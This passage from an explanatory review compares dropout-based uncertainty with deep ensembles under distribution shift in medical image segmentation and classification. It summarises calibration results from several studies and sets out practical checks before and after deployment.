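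The paper explains that a network of rectified linear units becomes a linear function far from its training data. Suppose its class score rises by 0.1 per unit of distance, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between masks. At 20 units the score is 2 ± 0.2, so the probability is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.021. At 100 units the score is 10 ± 1, and the probability is 0.99995 with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. A higher dropout rate makes the passes disagree about the class only if some masks reverse the slope. The researchers warn against generalising from these two-dimensional data, which are far simpler than photographs and scans, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the dropout rate.

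### Same dropout, different response to a new scanner setting

Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2023) compared two brain MRI networks with identical dropout settings in *Acquisition-invariant brain MRI segmentation with informative uncertainties*. The researchers chose dropout rates of 5% in the first layer and 50% in the others to maximise the variance of the layers' outputs, and both networks ran 50 passes. The training scans were simulated from measurements of 27 people. One simulated scanner setting, the inversion time (a delay that affects the contrast between tissues), ranged from 600 to 1,200 milliseconds in training and from 100 to 2,000 in testing.

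The baseline network received only the images. The second network also received the scanner settings, was trained on contrasts simulated anew throughout training, and had an extra loss that made its features similar for all contrasts of the same brain. Outside the training range, the second network's estimates of white matter volume became clearly more uncertain, while the baseline's uncertainty stayed fairly constant.

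The dropout settings were the same, so the difference must come from the rest of the design, though the comparison can't show which of the three changes mattered most. The second network was also more uncertain on familiar scans. Borges and colleagues therefore recommend using relative changes in uncertainty instead of a fixed threshold.

### Detecting a shift is easier than staying calibrated

In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) found that dropout detected a shift in prostate scans for radiotherapy. They trained a U-Net on patients' MRI scans and learned the dropout rates with Concrete dropout, which gave an average rate of 0.09. They then ran 50 passes on 65 new scans from 10 patients and on scans of 10 healthy volunteers taken with a different MRI contrast.

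| | Dice, patients | Dice, volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.857 | 0.646 |
| Bladder | 0.948 | 0.783 |
| Rectum | 0.866 | 0.637 |

The mean mutual information of each scan perfectly separated the volunteers from the patients. This is better than the result on the seismic surveys, where learned dropout had no epistemic uncertainty at an unfamiliar salt dome. But with only ten volunteers, a method that misses one such scan in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The volunteers differed from the patients in anatomy as well as contrast, partly because the patients followed a drinking schedule that filled their bladders.

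The study also didn't measure calibration on the volunteers' scans. Higher uncertainty than usual is enough to identify a shifted scan, but the network stays calibrated only if its uncertainty rises by the same amount as its error rate.

### Tests of the dropout rate under shift

Few studies vary the dropout rate on shifted images. Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, did so for one shift, from CT to MRI. They trained a U-Net with dropout after every convolution on abdominal CT scans, tested it on MRI scans, and compared dropout rates of 0.01 and 0.05 at prediction time, using 20 passes. They also reported results for a single network without sampling and an ensemble of 20 networks.

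| Method | Dice, CT | NLL, CT | NLL, MRI | ECE, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.044 | 0.72 | 0.064 |
| Dropout, rate 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.041 | 0.67 | 0.062 |
| Dropout, rate 0.05 | 0.863 | 0.028 | 0.57 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble | 0.88 | 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.056 |

The higher rate helped on the MRI scans and cost 0.009 in Dice on the CT scans. The gain is small compared with the damage from the shift, which multiplied the NLL of every method by at least 14. Dropout at 0.05 had the lowest NLL on CT, but the ensemble had the lowest on MRI, so the familiar scans would have pointed to the wrong method. (The paper also gives an ECE of 0.0911 for this dropout rate on CT, some 30 times the value at 0.01. This is probably a misprint, since the other scores improved.)

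Javanbakhat and colleagues partly justify the rate of 0.05 by its better calibration in these same results, so the choice was not independent of the MRI scans. A rate of 0.1 lowered Dice on CT to 0.811, and they don't report calibration at that rate. Higher rates might therefore have further improved calibration on MRI while considerably reducing accuracy.

Comparisons of dropout positions under shift are also rare. The advertising study described earlier favoured dropout throughout the network, but a model that predicts clicks is very different from a segmentation network. The tests of Rate-In on corrupted images didn't measure calibration.

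### Dropout and ensembles on the same shifted data

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start, and the disagreement between them is used as the measure of uncertainty. Ensembles are usually thought to handle shift better than dropout. *Lost in the Folds* (2026), a study of medical segmentation, cites earlier evidence that ensembles consistently beat dropout in calibration, robustness to shift and failure detection. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* cites a 2023 study that found ensembles more robust than any single Bayesian method. But it also cites work showing that an ensemble isn't necessarily better calibrated than its members.

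In Javanbakhat and colleagues' tests, whether dropout or an ensemble was better calibrated depended on the kind of shift. On severely blurred brain MRI scans, dropout at a rate of 0.2 had a lower ECE and NLL than the ensemble, which made wrong predictions with high confidence. The ensemble was also worse calibrated on rotated scans. On kidney scans with blanked-out rectangles, the ensemble did better. Its ECE rose from 0.0003 to 0.022, while dropout's rose from 0.0001 to 0.029. A third method, which collects sets of weights at intervals during one long training run, had an ECE of only 0.003 on these kidney scans but was no better than the others on the MRI scans.

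Both methods can also miss the same changes. In *Uncertainty-aware retinal layer segmentation in OCT through probabilistic signed distance functions* (2024), the uncertainty from 15 dropout passes and from five networks reacted strongly to shadows and blinks in retinal scans, but not to other kinds of image noise.

Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, trained on one public breast ultrasound dataset and tested on another. The mean Dice coefficient on the second dataset was 0.486, compared with 0.773 for a network trained on that dataset. The ECE was 0.0367 for ten dropout passes and 0.0300 for the ensemble, a difference that looks small.

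The gap is larger when measured by entropy. If the less likely of two classes has probability e, the entropy is at least 1.39e. With dropout, the mean entropy was 0.009, so the average predicted probability of error was at most about 0.65%, but 4.05% of the pixels were wrong. With the ensemble, the mean entropy was 0.021, so the predicted probability was at most 1.5%, but 3.93% of the pixels were wrong. The actual error rate was therefore at least 6 times the predicted rate with dropout and at least 2.6 times with the ensemble. Musah and colleagues don't state the dropout rate, and a higher one might have narrowed the gap.

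Dropout can also be combined with a deep ensemble. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) includes a shift between countries. In one set of results, the ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for dropout and from 0.03 to 0.07 for a deep ensemble, but stayed at 0.02 for an ensemble whose members also used dropout. On breast ultrasound, however, the combination had an ECE of 0.0303, no better than the ensemble alone.

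An ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 times the training and storage of a single dropout network. At prediction time, 20 networks need about as much computation as 20 full dropout passes, and an ensemble of five needs less. Musah and colleagues report that their methods took 10 to 25 times as long as a single pass. Dropout needs clearly less computation at prediction time only if it comes late in the network, because the early layers then run only once.

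Ensembles can share early layers too. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, compared ten dropout passes at a rate of 0.2 with ten decoders that share one encoder. On ordinary street scenes, the ten decoders had the best calibration and uncertainty quality, but they were much slower and slightly less accurate than a single pass. Like late dropout, the ten decoders can't reveal what the shared encoder missed.

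Many medical teams already have five networks because nnU-Net trains one for each cross-validation fold. *Lost in the Folds* warns that these are not a substitute for a deep ensemble. Each network is trained without a different part of the data, so the networks may disagree about a rare structure just because some were trained without examples of it.

### When the threshold stays fixed

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, applied a complete review system to a second dataset without changing anything. The system sent images with high mutual information or an intermediate cancer probability to a radiologist. It used an ensemble of five networks rather than dropout, but dropout needs the same kind of threshold.

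| | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malignant images | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| AUROC for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 83.7% |

The system became more cautious, which is safer than confident errors, but a system that refers five images out of six saves little work.

The change in prevalence alone would spoil the calibration. The odds of cancer were about 2.5 to 1 in the original dataset and 0.62 to 1 in the second, a fourfold drop. Even if each class of image, malignant or benign, looked the same in both datasets, a predicted probability of 0.8 should become 0.5, and 0.5 should become 0.2. No dropout rate can make this correction, because a single image contains no information about how common cancer is at the clinic. Temperature scaling can't make it either, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling can,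 because it adds a constant to the score. The lower AUROC suggests that the images differed as well, and the two datasets also marked the nodules differently.

### Checks before deployment

The most informative test leaves out whole hospitals or sensors. With data from four hospitals, a team can choose the dropout rate on three and test it on the fourth, repeating until each hospital has been the test site once. If the best rate is 0.05 in one round and 0.3 in another, a single rate is unlikely to suit a fifth hospital. A random split of the pooled images would not show this variation, because every hospital would appear in both the tuning and test sets.

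Duplicate images can also make a test too easy. Musah and colleagues found some in their training dataset. The Dice coefficient in cross-validation was 0.751 with the duplicates and 0.714 to 0.721 without them.

A setting also needs retesting when the architecture changes. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) trained networks on real and simulated street scenes and tested each on the other kind. They compared dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames, alone and combined, with three feature extractors. Some combinations did around 75% better than a single pass, while others did worse. Smith and Ferrie conclude that generalisation is not guaranteed.

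Results should include the worst group as well as the average. If the ECE is 0.02 on clear days and 0.30 in fog, and 5% of the images are foggy, the average is only 0.034. The same applies to accuracy. UNet-Res, one of the tumour networks tested by Wong and colleagues, had Dice coefficients below 0.6 on the tumour core for a subset of patients, which the average alone would not show. Very small groups can look bad by chance, so results should also give each group's size.

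The team can use a small labelled sample from the new site to correct the uncertainty estimates. Sadib and colleagues call for recalibration at each site, which for numerical outputs can mean just refitting the scale factor C. Rescaling helps only if wrong predictions at the new site still have higher uncertainty than correct ones, so the team should check this first. If wrong predictions don't have higher uncertainty, the network needs new training data or a different source of uncertainty.

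### Checks after deployment

A team can do some monitoring without labels by tracking the average uncertainty and the share of cases above the threshold. If 31% of images normally go to review, the share among 100 independent images varies by about 5 percentage points, so a share above 45% is a strong sign of change. The jump to 84% in the thyroid study would be obvious within a day or two at a busy clinic.

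However, uncertainty can stay steady when conditions change. In Borges and colleagues' tests, the baseline's uncertainty hardly changed with new scanner settings. It is therefore also worth recording scanner models, software versions and weather, and comparing the images with the training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* suggests separate anomaly detection for this purpose.

The only direct way to check for confident errors is to regularly label a random sample that includes cases the system did not flag. Suppose 1% of unflagged predictions are normally wrong. Five or more errors in a random sample of 100 unflagged predictions would then occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the error rate rose to 5%, the sample would contain that many errors only slightly more than half the time, so the team would need to repeat the check or label more cases.
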